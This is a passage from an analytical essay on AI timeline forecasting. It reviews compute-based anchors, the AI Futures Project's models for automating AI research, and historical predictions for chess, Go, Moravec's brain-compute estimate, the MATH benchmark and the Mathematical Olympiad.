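Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that even speculative reasoning of this kind can be better than extrapolating from what AI can do now. Extrapolation works well for tasks on which AI already has some success, but for tasks that AI can't do at all, people tend to imagine a better version of the current technology. For instance, a 2016 table of AI's important abilities did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions. Erdil makes the same criticism of an estimate that AI would raise output by only 0.7% over ten years, which considered only tasks that existing systems could help with.

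Erdil instead asks what would be sufficient to match the brain. The answer is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to run a model, 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, as much data as a person sees in a lifetime, and a learning method as good as the brain's. Developers can already supply everything except the learning method. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ FLOP, a limit that Erdil takes from physics. If developers have used about 10³⁰ FLOP in total so far, and the amount they still need is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude up to 10⁴⁵, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover 3 of the 15 remaining orders of magnitude:

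chance by 2030 = 3/(45 − 30) = 20%

Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse learning method with more compute.

The result depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. With an upper limit of 10⁴⁰ instead of 10⁴⁵, the first answer would be 30%. If Erdil had spread the probability evenly over FLOP instead of over orders of magnitude, almost all of it would lie just below the upper limit, and the chance by 2030 would be practically zero. Spreading it over orders of magnitude is also an assumption, though a more sensible one when nobody knows the scale of the answer.

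Erdil's argument is strongest for tasks that current systems fail at completely, where a comparison with the brain at least suggests that the task is possible with a finite amount of compute.

### The forecast six years later

By 2026 most forecasts of AGI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 in 2022. In his review, Alexander attributes the change mainly to the input trends, using a 2025 evaluation of Davidson's model in which John Crox compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's later data.

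| Yearly growth | Expected | Estimated from later data |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of methods | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra and Davidson estimated spending and prices fairly accurately. They did not allow for longer training runs, which explains some of the difference in compute. About three-quarters of the total error, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from underestimating improvements in methods.

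Cotra had warned that this part of the model had received the least attention. The main source was a paper on image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match one 2012 system had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear benchmark. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching the 2012 system, so even the paper's original rate, about 1.7-fold a year, would have been too low.

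Putting the later growth rates into Davidson's model moves its date for AGI from 2043 to about 2030. A similar calculation for Cotra's anchors starts from GPT-3's training compute of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in mid-2020 and assumes constant growth.

| Anchor | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
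| Medium horizon | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2038 |

Cotra's dates were later than those in the middle column because the report assumed that growth would slow. At the faster rate, developers would pass all six medians within a 13-year span, even though the largest is ten trillion times the smallest. Alexander therefore concludes that the much-criticized choice of anchors mattered less than one neglected growth rate. Using only the anchor for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would also have barely changed the result.

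The faster rate is uncertain and might not last. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate that efficiency improves sixfold a year, twice the rate Crox used. Cotra's model put the chance of a date as early as the current median forecast below 10%, partly because it treated growth as known. Alexander credits Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research with criticizing this overconfidence and correctly predicting faster progress in methods, though Hobbhahn had two more years of data than Cotra.

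The corrected date of 2030 is not evidence that Davidson put the threshold in the right place. It agrees with other current forecasts, but those could be wrong too, and Alexander admits that the anchors may have averaged out to a plausible number by luck. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility that social pressure influenced the result. If Cotra had used the right growth rate in 2020 and got a date of 2030, she might have adjusted other assumptions until the date seemed more reasonable. Nobody can check this, but Cotra's openness about weak inputs is some evidence against it.

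Forecasters can check growth rates every year, but so far they have learned very little about the threshold. At 10.7-fold growth, effective compute has passed the median of the lifetime anchor, which had only 5% of the weight, and is just reaching the range of the short-horizon anchor. If growth continues at that rate until 2034, effective compute will have passed about 70% of Cotra's distribution. If transformative AI has not arrived by then, most of the distribution will have been too low.

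## Estimating when AI research will be automated

Cotra estimated a compute requirement from the brain because in 2020 no AI system did much of a researcher's work. Programmers at the leading AI companies now rely on AI every day, so forecasters can try to date the automation of AI research from progress they have already observed. The most detailed attempt comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. Three of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, publish separate forecasts from a shared model.

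### Two milestones

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides AI research into coding and research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In the model, an AI qualifies once a present-day company would progress as fast with AI doing all the coding, using at most 5% of the company's compute, as it would with people doing all the coding without AI.

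A Superhuman AI Researcher must also match the research taste of a human team whose members are all as good as the company's best researcher, while using at most 1% of the company's compute. At that point the company no longer needs human researchers.

These definitions are much clearer than "can do a paralegal's work", but no company will run the comparison, because it would have to stop its engineers from working or take away their AI. Forecasters therefore have to use other measurements to infer when AI crosses the threshold.

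### From a required horizon to effective compute

The December 2025 model starts from METR's time horizons. It works in four steps:

1. Convert METR's trend over time into a relation between horizons and effective compute.
2. Choose the horizon that an Automated Coder would need.
3. Extend the relation to that horizon and read off the effective compute.
4. Project when a leading company will reach that level, allowing for changes in compute, staff and the help that AI gives to research.

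Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, models have an 80% horizon of one hour, and the horizon doubles every four months. Each order of magnitude of effective compute then brings three doublings. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, reaching it takes 11 doublings, or 3.7 orders of magnitude of effective compute.

The model repeats the calculation many times with different input values, which gives a distribution of dates. It improves on METR's straight line because it can represent a slowdown in compute. But each forecaster has to choose the required horizon, which the model doesn't measure.

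Forecasters differ widely on the 80% time horizon needed to automate AI research. Kokotajlo's central estimate was three years of work, until he cut it to one year in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland's estimate in the original model was about 125 years. Kokotajlo wrote in December that he didn't know whether one month would be enough or whether it would take a century. One month and a century are about ten doublings apart, or more than three years at four months per doubling.

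The requirement also depends on which tasks people use to measure the horizon. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, 50% horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies. A requirement of "one year" could therefore refer to very different levels of ability.

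By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted the approach itself, writing in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. The event may therefore have no definite threshold on the chosen scale, which is the most damaging version of the objection.

### Whether each doubling gets easier

Kokotajlo and Lifland also assume that horizons will grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less effective compute than the one before. If the next doubling takes d months at a constant growth rate of effective compute, and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, then

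time for n doublings = d(1 − r^n)/(1 − r)

When r is below 1, the total time never exceeds d/(1 − r), however many doublings the threshold requires, and the horizon becomes infinite once that much time has passed. The table continues the earlier example, in which the horizon is one hour and the next doubling takes four months. Effective compute grows tenfold a year in the example, so each figure is both a number of years and a number of orders of magnitude of effective compute.

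| Required 80% horizon | Each doubling 10% easier | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| One year | 2.3 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| Three years | 2.4 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| 125 years | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15.1 |
| Infinite | 3.3 | never | never |

If doublings get easier, the horizon required to automate AI research has little effect on the forecast date. A forecaster who chooses a one-year horizon and one who chooses 125 years predict dates only six months apart. If doublings get harder, their dates are nine years apart. However, the accelerating curve adds a parameter, r, that nobody has measured well.

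That number has a large effect in the full model too. Thomas Kwa reports in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which METR published as a research note in February 2026, that changing it can move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo found that assuming equal doublings would delay his own date by five years, to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, gave him 2030.

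The blogger titotal had already criticized the accelerating curve in a review of the group's earlier model, arguing that it had little theoretical support and fitted METR's past data poorly. Such a curve also means that today's horizon has almost no effect on the forecast. In the table's example, the horizon becomes infinite in 3.3 years whether models start at one hour or one second, if the next doubling takes four months. Lifland accepted some of titotal's criticisms and agreed to change the write-up, but the group kept the accelerating curve as its central case.

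A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the new model raised a different objection, that an AI doesn't need an infinite horizon to be superhuman. A programmer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on software does about ten years of it, so an AI with a reliable ten-year horizon would already be superhuman. The physicist also pointed out that chess programs passed the best human players long ago and kept improving at a finite rate. He or she preferred to assume that each doubling of the horizon takes the same time, and to set a much lower requirement, perhaps one month at 80% success.

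Kokotajlo defended the accelerating curve with a simple model of how people and AI improve their work over time. Suppose an AI starts with a better first attempt, but a person makes faster progress after that. The person catches up after

horizon = AI's head start/(person's gain per hour − AI's gain per hour)

If the AI's head start is 10 points and the person gains one point per hour more than the AI, the horizon is 10 hours. If the AI's hourly gain then rises by a steady quarter of a point each year, the horizon grows to about 13 hours after one year, 20 after two and 40 after three. In the fourth year it becomes infinite because the person never catches up.

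The physicist replied that extra time brings smaller and smaller gains, for people as well as for AI, until it stops helping. Kokotajlo agreed but said that versions of his model with curved lines behave similarly. This seems right. His model shows that an infinite horizon makes sense and that steady progress could produce one, but it doesn't give a date or show that growth must speed up noticeably before an AI is good enough to replace a company's programmers.

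Kokotajlo called equal doublings with a lower requirement a reasonable view, and the model lets users choose it. The two settings must be consistent with each other. As he interprets the horizon, an AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which equal doublings never produce. Someone who prefers equal doublings therefore needs a different interpretation of the horizon, and probably a different requirement.

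METR's data does not yet show whether growth is exponential or faster. Growth has been faster since 2024, which is consistent with an accelerating curve, but in December Kokotajlo thought it more likely that companies had rapidly increased their spending on reinforcement learning, which they could not keep doing at the same pace. Other benchmarks had sped up at the same time, including ones that nobody expects to grow faster than exponentially. He also worried that METR might stop measuring horizons by 2027, because tasks that take people months are expensive to build and time. Forecasters would then lose the series when they needed it to distinguish the curves.

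### Extrapolating the speed-up of engineers

The August update adds two ways to locate the Automated Coder without a horizon. The one its forecasters prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. If it doubles every d months, then

months to Automated Coder = d × log₂((U_AC − 1)/(U_now − 1))

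where U_now is today's uplift and U_AC is the uplift when the Automated Coder arrives. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20. That gives 21 months, or May 2028. The table changes one estimate at a time.

| Estimate changed | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
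| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift now 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |

The required uplift affects the date less than the required horizon did. Raising it from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months, while the horizon requirements varied by a factor of more than a thousand. But the trend still doesn't determine the required uplift. The full model implies an uplift of 32 at the threshold, and the forecasters lowered it because AI can complete coding tasks less efficiently than the model assumes.

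The larger problem is measuring today's uplift. METR found a speed-up factor of only 1.04 to 1.2 in an experiment, but thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the average estimate was 4. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose judgment Kokotajlo respects, privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. In the table, the dates based on the experiment and the survey differ by up to two and a half years.

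There is also little evidence for the growth rate. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey was about an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to colleagues. The two surveys also aren't directly comparable, because the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

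If staff always exaggerate the uplift minus 1 by the same factor, the estimated doubling time will still be correct, but the estimated date will be too early. At Kokotajlo's doubling time, a threefold exaggeration would make it about eight months too early. If the exaggeration grows as AI becomes more impressive, the estimated doubling time will be wrong too.

### Extrapolating revenue

The other new method uses the revenue of the leading AI developer. Lifland and colleagues fitted revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that it had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. The index was rising by about 15 points a year, so the fit implies tenfold annual growth, in line with Anthropic's recent growth. They expected growth to slow and used a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

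A forecaster then has to guess what a company's revenue would be when it first had an Automated Coder. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a tenfold error in this guess moves the date by 15 months. A comment on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* proposes one natural marker, the point at which revenue from AI coding approaches the combined income of all software engineers.

Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on more than ability. A company can earn more by devoting more of its chips to customers or by raising its profit margin. It could also keep an Automated Coder for its own research and earn nothing from it directly.

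The forecasters combined the three methods, giving uplift the most weight. The methods produced similar dates, which surprised them and made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs before seeing the dates, which makes the agreement more impressive. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit they may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift formula before choosing his uplift estimates.

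The estimates varied less between methods than between forecasters. Kokotajlo's overall median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. A reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for a later milestone were no closer together than before. Lifland called this somewhat concerning, and Kokotajlo agreed.

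### Replacing the threshold with a gradual curve

Kwa's research note proposes a simpler model with eight parameters instead of 33. It has no required horizon and no moment of full automation. Instead, the share f of research tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute E:

f = 1/(1 + exp(−v(ln E − ln E₅₀)))

This is again a logistic curve, where E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks and v sets how quickly the share, f, rises. Raising f from 50% to 73% requires multiplying effective compute by e^(1/v). Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so the multiplier is between 4.5 and 67.

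Most of the distance lies beyond 73%. The last column of the table assumes that effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the product of Kwa's starting rates of 2.6-fold for compute and fivefold for methods.

| 1/v | Increase from 50% to 73% | Increase from 50% to 90% | Increase from 50% to 99% | Years from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5-fold | 27-fold | 1,000-fold | 2.7 |
| 3 | 20-fold | 730-fold | 970,000-fold | 5.4 |
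| 4.2 | 67-fold | 10,000-fold | 240 million-fold | 7.5 |

In the full model, growth is not constant. Kwa assumes that people remain the bottleneck and concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do, so research labor becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive. At 50% automation the factor is 2, and at 99% it is 100. This labor combines with compute to improve methods:

yearly gain in S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

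S is the efficiency of methods, L is human labor, C is compute, and E is C times S. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and compute contribute. With a higher β, the difficulty of finding further improvements rises faster. As f rises, methods improve faster, which raises E and then f again. Slower growth in compute and hiring after 2029 dampens this feedback.

Kwa's median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032, and this result depends most on β and v. The model excludes accelerating horizons and complete automation, which shows that an early date doesn't require either assumption. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

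That confidence seems too strong. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours and describes its inputs as educated guesses. Kwa also didn't expect to be able to test it on data from before 2026, because AI had automated so little research by then. Because the model is closely related to the AI Futures Model, agreement between the two is only modest evidence for either.

Gradual automation removes the need for a single threshold, because each research task has its own, and f is the share that AI has passed. Forecasters can track f over time, whereas they can't measure partial progress toward a single event, such as a company dismissing its last engineer. But they still need the curve's midpoint and slope, which they can't get from the compute trend. Kwa assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. If it was 25%, the midpoint is at 5 to 100 times that month's effective compute, depending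 on the slope v.

Two good measurements of f, a year apart, would give both numbers. Suppose f rises from 30% to 45% in a year. If its log-odds keep rising at that rate, f will reach 99% in another 7.4 years. The wait would be 5.4 years if the second measurement should have been 50%, and 11 years if it should have been 40%. Current measurements have much larger errors than these. Kokotajlo considered uplift figures from 1.04 to 4, which correspond to automated shares of 4% to 75% in Kwa's formula.

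### How the published dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has published its forecasts often enough to show what makes such dates change. The table gives the median dates of the two forecasters with the longest record.

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Milestone | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | Superhuman Coder | – |
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | Automated Coder | Method |
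| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Automated Coder | Trend, and Kokotajlo's threshold |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Automated Coder | Method |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Trend and method |

The first forecasts accompanied the scenario *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). In these forecasts, 2027 was the most likely single year, but the medians were later. Their milestone, the Superhuman Coder, is harder to reach than an Automated Coder because it must also be far faster and cheaper than people.

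The group's forecasts moved later during 2025, mostly because it rebuilt its model. With Lifland's estimates, the old model gave January 2027 for the Superhuman Coder and the new one gave December 2031. About two of the five added years came from projecting less help from AI before full automation. The old model left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements and had a bug that exaggerated AI's help. Three other changes added about a year each: slower projected growth in compute and staff, the need for compute to run experiments, and revised estimates, mainly of how horizons grow.

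Lifland's published median moved by only about two years because he had distrusted the old model and already placed his own date later than its output.

In April 2026 the forecast dates moved about a year and a half earlier, mainly because the forecasters now estimated a faster trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That cut moves the date about six months earlier if every doubling takes the same time, but only two months earlier if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Lifland's date moved about as far without any such cut. Kokotajlo's cut is still the only threshold change the group has singled out to explain a new date.

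In the same month, FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the April 2025 forecasts, changed its date for the Superhuman Coder from 2032 to 2031. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) bases the change on how closely events had resembled the scenario, not on a new estimate of a trend or threshold.

The August update added the uplift and revenue methods, and the dates moved by several months. The forecasters also made the dates conditional on companies advancing as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow them. They remained very uncertain, and Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

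Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, again assuming no deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of its arrival before 2029. Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast overall as it had historically. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

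They used several methods to estimate a new date:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the reported speed-up of staff exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the automation of research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
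| Keep only the model's simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last method is the weakest because, if fewer than one simulation in 25 matches what happened, the matching ones probably contain unusual combinations of inputs. Those simulations are a reliable guide if the model is sound and its central estimates were wrong, but not if the model itself is wrong. Lifland and colleagues explored both possibilities and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted dates moved later.

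An advantage of measuring research taste is that the milestone compares AI with the best human researchers, so a test that people also take can show where the threshold lies, much as Elo ratings do for Go. But the test may not cover the whole skill. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert researchers on tasks with checkable answers, but he still estimated that the easier Automated Coder milestone was more than two years away.

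Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes METR's assessment seriously but does not accept the new date. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He agrees that forecasts should have moved earlier, but thinks much of the change was overdue because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going. He also warns that small differences in the rate of acceleration can greatly shift the date.

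## Past forecasts of human-level performance from trends

Nobody can check today's forecasts of automated AI research until their dates arrive, but people have been predicting when machines would match human performance since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Some forecasters knew exactly where the threshold was and others had to guess, so comparing their records gives some idea of how much knowing the threshold helps.

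### Chess

In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1968 the international master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in the next ten years, and he won the bet. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* recounts that a panel of experts in 1984 disagreed about whether a computer would ever defeat the top human player.

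By then forecasters had a trend to work with, because programs that played against people had Elo ratings on the same scale as the champion's. These ratings rose as faster computers let programs search deeper. In experiments around 1980, the computer scientist Ken Thompson found that each extra half-move of search (one move by one player) added about 200 rating points. Searching one half-move deeper takes roughly six times as much computing, so if computer speed doubles every d years,

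rating points gained per year = 200/(d × log₂(6))

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives a doubling time of two years for the decades after the Second World War and 18 months for the 1980s. With these doubling times, the formula gives gains of 39 and 52 chess rating points a year, respectively. The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that computers gained about 45 points a year while the best human rating barely changed, and he predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997.

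Others who looked at the same history were less accurate. One writer on computer chess expected a machine to be among the top three players by 1998 but thought it might take until 2022 to beat the champion. The writer also predicted that Kasparov would not lose before 2000, provided he could study the machine's games. IBM did not let him study them before the 1997 match.

Luck also affected the date. If half of all games are draws, a machine rated 100 points below the champion has about a 9% chance of winning a six-game match. An equally rated machine has a 39% chance, and one rated 100 points above the champion has a 77% chance. A machine improving by 45 points a year takes more than four years to gain those 200 points, so an error of a year or two is weak evidence of the forecast's quality. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996.

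The chess threshold was stable only in rating points. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second in 1997. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone examined fewer than 20,000 a second and won a tournament with results that matched a rating of nearly 2,900, above Kasparov's at the time of the 1997 match. Better methods had reduced the search speed needed for that level of play about 10,000-fold in 12 years.

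### Go

Go had an equally clear threshold. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap, so a program has caught up with professionals when it can beat them without one.

Progress toward that point was uneven. Atlas Obscura's *Finally, A Computer Beat a Human Champion in the Game of Go* reports that Go programs seemed stuck after Deep Blue's victory. In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, complained that the best of them still couldn't beat good human players. By then the French programmer Rémi Coulom and others had already written stronger programs, which judged a position by playing out many partly random games from it.

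In 2008 a Go program beat a professional with a nine-stone handicap, and by 2012 another needed only four stones. The Escapist's *Computer Beats Grandmaster Yoda at Go* reports that Coulom's program Crazy Stone still had a four-stone handicap when it beat the professional Norimoto Yoda in 2014. A straight line from 2008 to 2014 would have reached zero stones in about 2019, but the handicap had not shrunk since 2012. Coulom guessed that it would take about ten more years for a program to win without a handicap.

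A team of 20 at DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*. The Go programmer David Fotland called the leap in performance "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in the magazine's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

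AlphaGo still searched through possible moves, but it used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions. Coulom guessed a date eight years too late because the old trend didn't reflect this new method or DeepMind's much larger resources.

Hsu did much better, predicting in 2007 that a machine would play at champion level within ten years. He was right about the date, although he expected the machine to rely on the kind of brute-force search that Deep Blue had used, and a different method succeeded.

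### Computers as powerful as brains

Moravec (1998) forecast human-level machines by extrapolating the falling price of computing power, because he had no ratings to extrapolate. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he wrote, "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power". His threshold was the computing power of the human brain.

He estimated it from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Therefore

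brain's power = 10⁶ × 10 × 100 × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ operations per second

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how both his estimate of this threshold and his dates changed over the years.

| Time of forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | about 2000 |
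| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | about 2030 |

The first and last dates are 46 years apart, mostly because Moravec later assumed a much smaller budget. His 1974 chart showed the cost of transistors falling 100-fold every decade. At that rate, the hundredfold increase in his estimate of the brain's computing power adds ten years, and the reduction in budget from a few billion dollars to $1,000 adds more than 30.

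The hardware arrived roughly when he expected, or earlier. By his own reckoning, several supercomputers passed 10¹³ operations a second in the early 2000s, before his forecast date of 2010 and the 2008 date that others give. Grace (2015) found that the price of computing was within about a factor of three of his later projection. In the early 2020s, graphics cards costing about $1,000 reached a peak of roughly 10¹⁴ simple operations a second.

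Human-level ability did not follow. Robotic vehicles in 2004 ran on about a billion operations a second, which Moravec compared to the brainpower of a guppy. He had foreseen part of the problem in 1998, when he wrote that nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. But even a free supercomputer would not have produced human-level ability, because nobody knew what program to run on it.

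No one could have trained a modern model on a computer that performs 10¹³ operations a second, because the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4 would take it about 1.6 million years. Running a trained model takes far less computation. Cotra (2026) estimates in *Hurtling through 2026* that a frontier model uses perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At 100 tokens a second, that is 4 × 10¹³ operations a second, which is between Moravec's last two estimates for the brain. His figure may therefore have been a reasonable guess at the computing speed needed to run a capable system.

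Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, thought instead that existing computers were already powerful enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec was right that researchers needed much more computing power, but they got the computing power and the methods at different times.

### The MATH benchmark

In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt started a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems that his group had created. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on it, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025.

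Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so AI passed 50% about three years earlier than forecast. The forecasters had given a score that high almost no probability. They also underestimated progress on MMLU's exam questions, predicting 57% when the result was about 68%. They slightly underestimated progress on a video benchmark, and were somewhat too optimistic about a benchmark that tested whether image models could resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

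Google published the 50.3% result on the day of the deadline. If it had waited a day, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked a little too high. The model, Minerva, was a version of PaLM trained further on mathematical text. The jump came from combining known techniques, and nothing in the earlier scores pointed to it.

The contest's software limited how wide a range the forecasters could give, but that doesn't fully explain the miss. Steinhardt had paid a respected forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit, and the group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would exceed 50.3% by 2026. One reader pointed out that few people had tried to solve the benchmark in 2021, so a wider range would have made sense. On LAMBADA, an earlier test of predicting missing words, the best score had risen from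 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

The next forecasts were better. In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own, listing ways models might improve and estimating how many points each would add. The best MATH score a year later was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) acknowledges that he forgot one important source of improvement, that larger models would also train on more data. Forecasters on the public platform Metaculus did about as well.

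The second forecast was easier because the score was no longer near the floor. Forecasters had also just learned how quickly a company could raise the score once it tried.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

About 8% of contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, win gold. In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky, looking for something to disagree about, each gave a probability that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025. Christiano (2022) records in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he gave 8% and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

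Many others also thought gold by 2025 was unlikely. In the 2022 tournament where superforecasters also predicted compute prices and spending, they gave it a 2.3% chance and AI experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The probability on a public prediction market set up for the bet was much higher, at 58% before one trader bet it down to 40%.

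People knew roughly how many points an Olympiad gold medal required, but Christiano noted that there was almost no trend to extrapolate. AI systems had no past scores, and companies had spent little on proving theorems. He thought an AI was most likely to win gold in a year with several problems that specialized software could solve mechanically.

In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad with 28 of 42 points. Experts had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took two to three days. A year later, Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, announced a score of 35 from a model that read the problems in English and finished within the contest's time limit. OpenAI reported reaching the same standard that month. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on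 the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who stressed that the method was not specific to the task. Neither gold-medal result came from the specialized solvers that Christiano and his readers had discussed.

Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years. No AI solved the problem that counted as hardest under his rule in those years, but several systems got perfect scores in 2026.

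The result is only weak evidence about whose forecasts to trust. Yudkowsky had given AI a 16% chance of winning gold, twice Christiano's 8%, so he gained log₂(16/8), or one bit of credit. If AI had failed to win gold, Christiano would have gained only log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit. Christiano still considered gold important evidence about AI timelines, and had said it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

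### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, a threshold on the same scale as the measured trend. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year afterward, and projected that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Cotra chose a figure between the 15 and 50 hours that those two rates would have produced within a year from January's level of about five hours.

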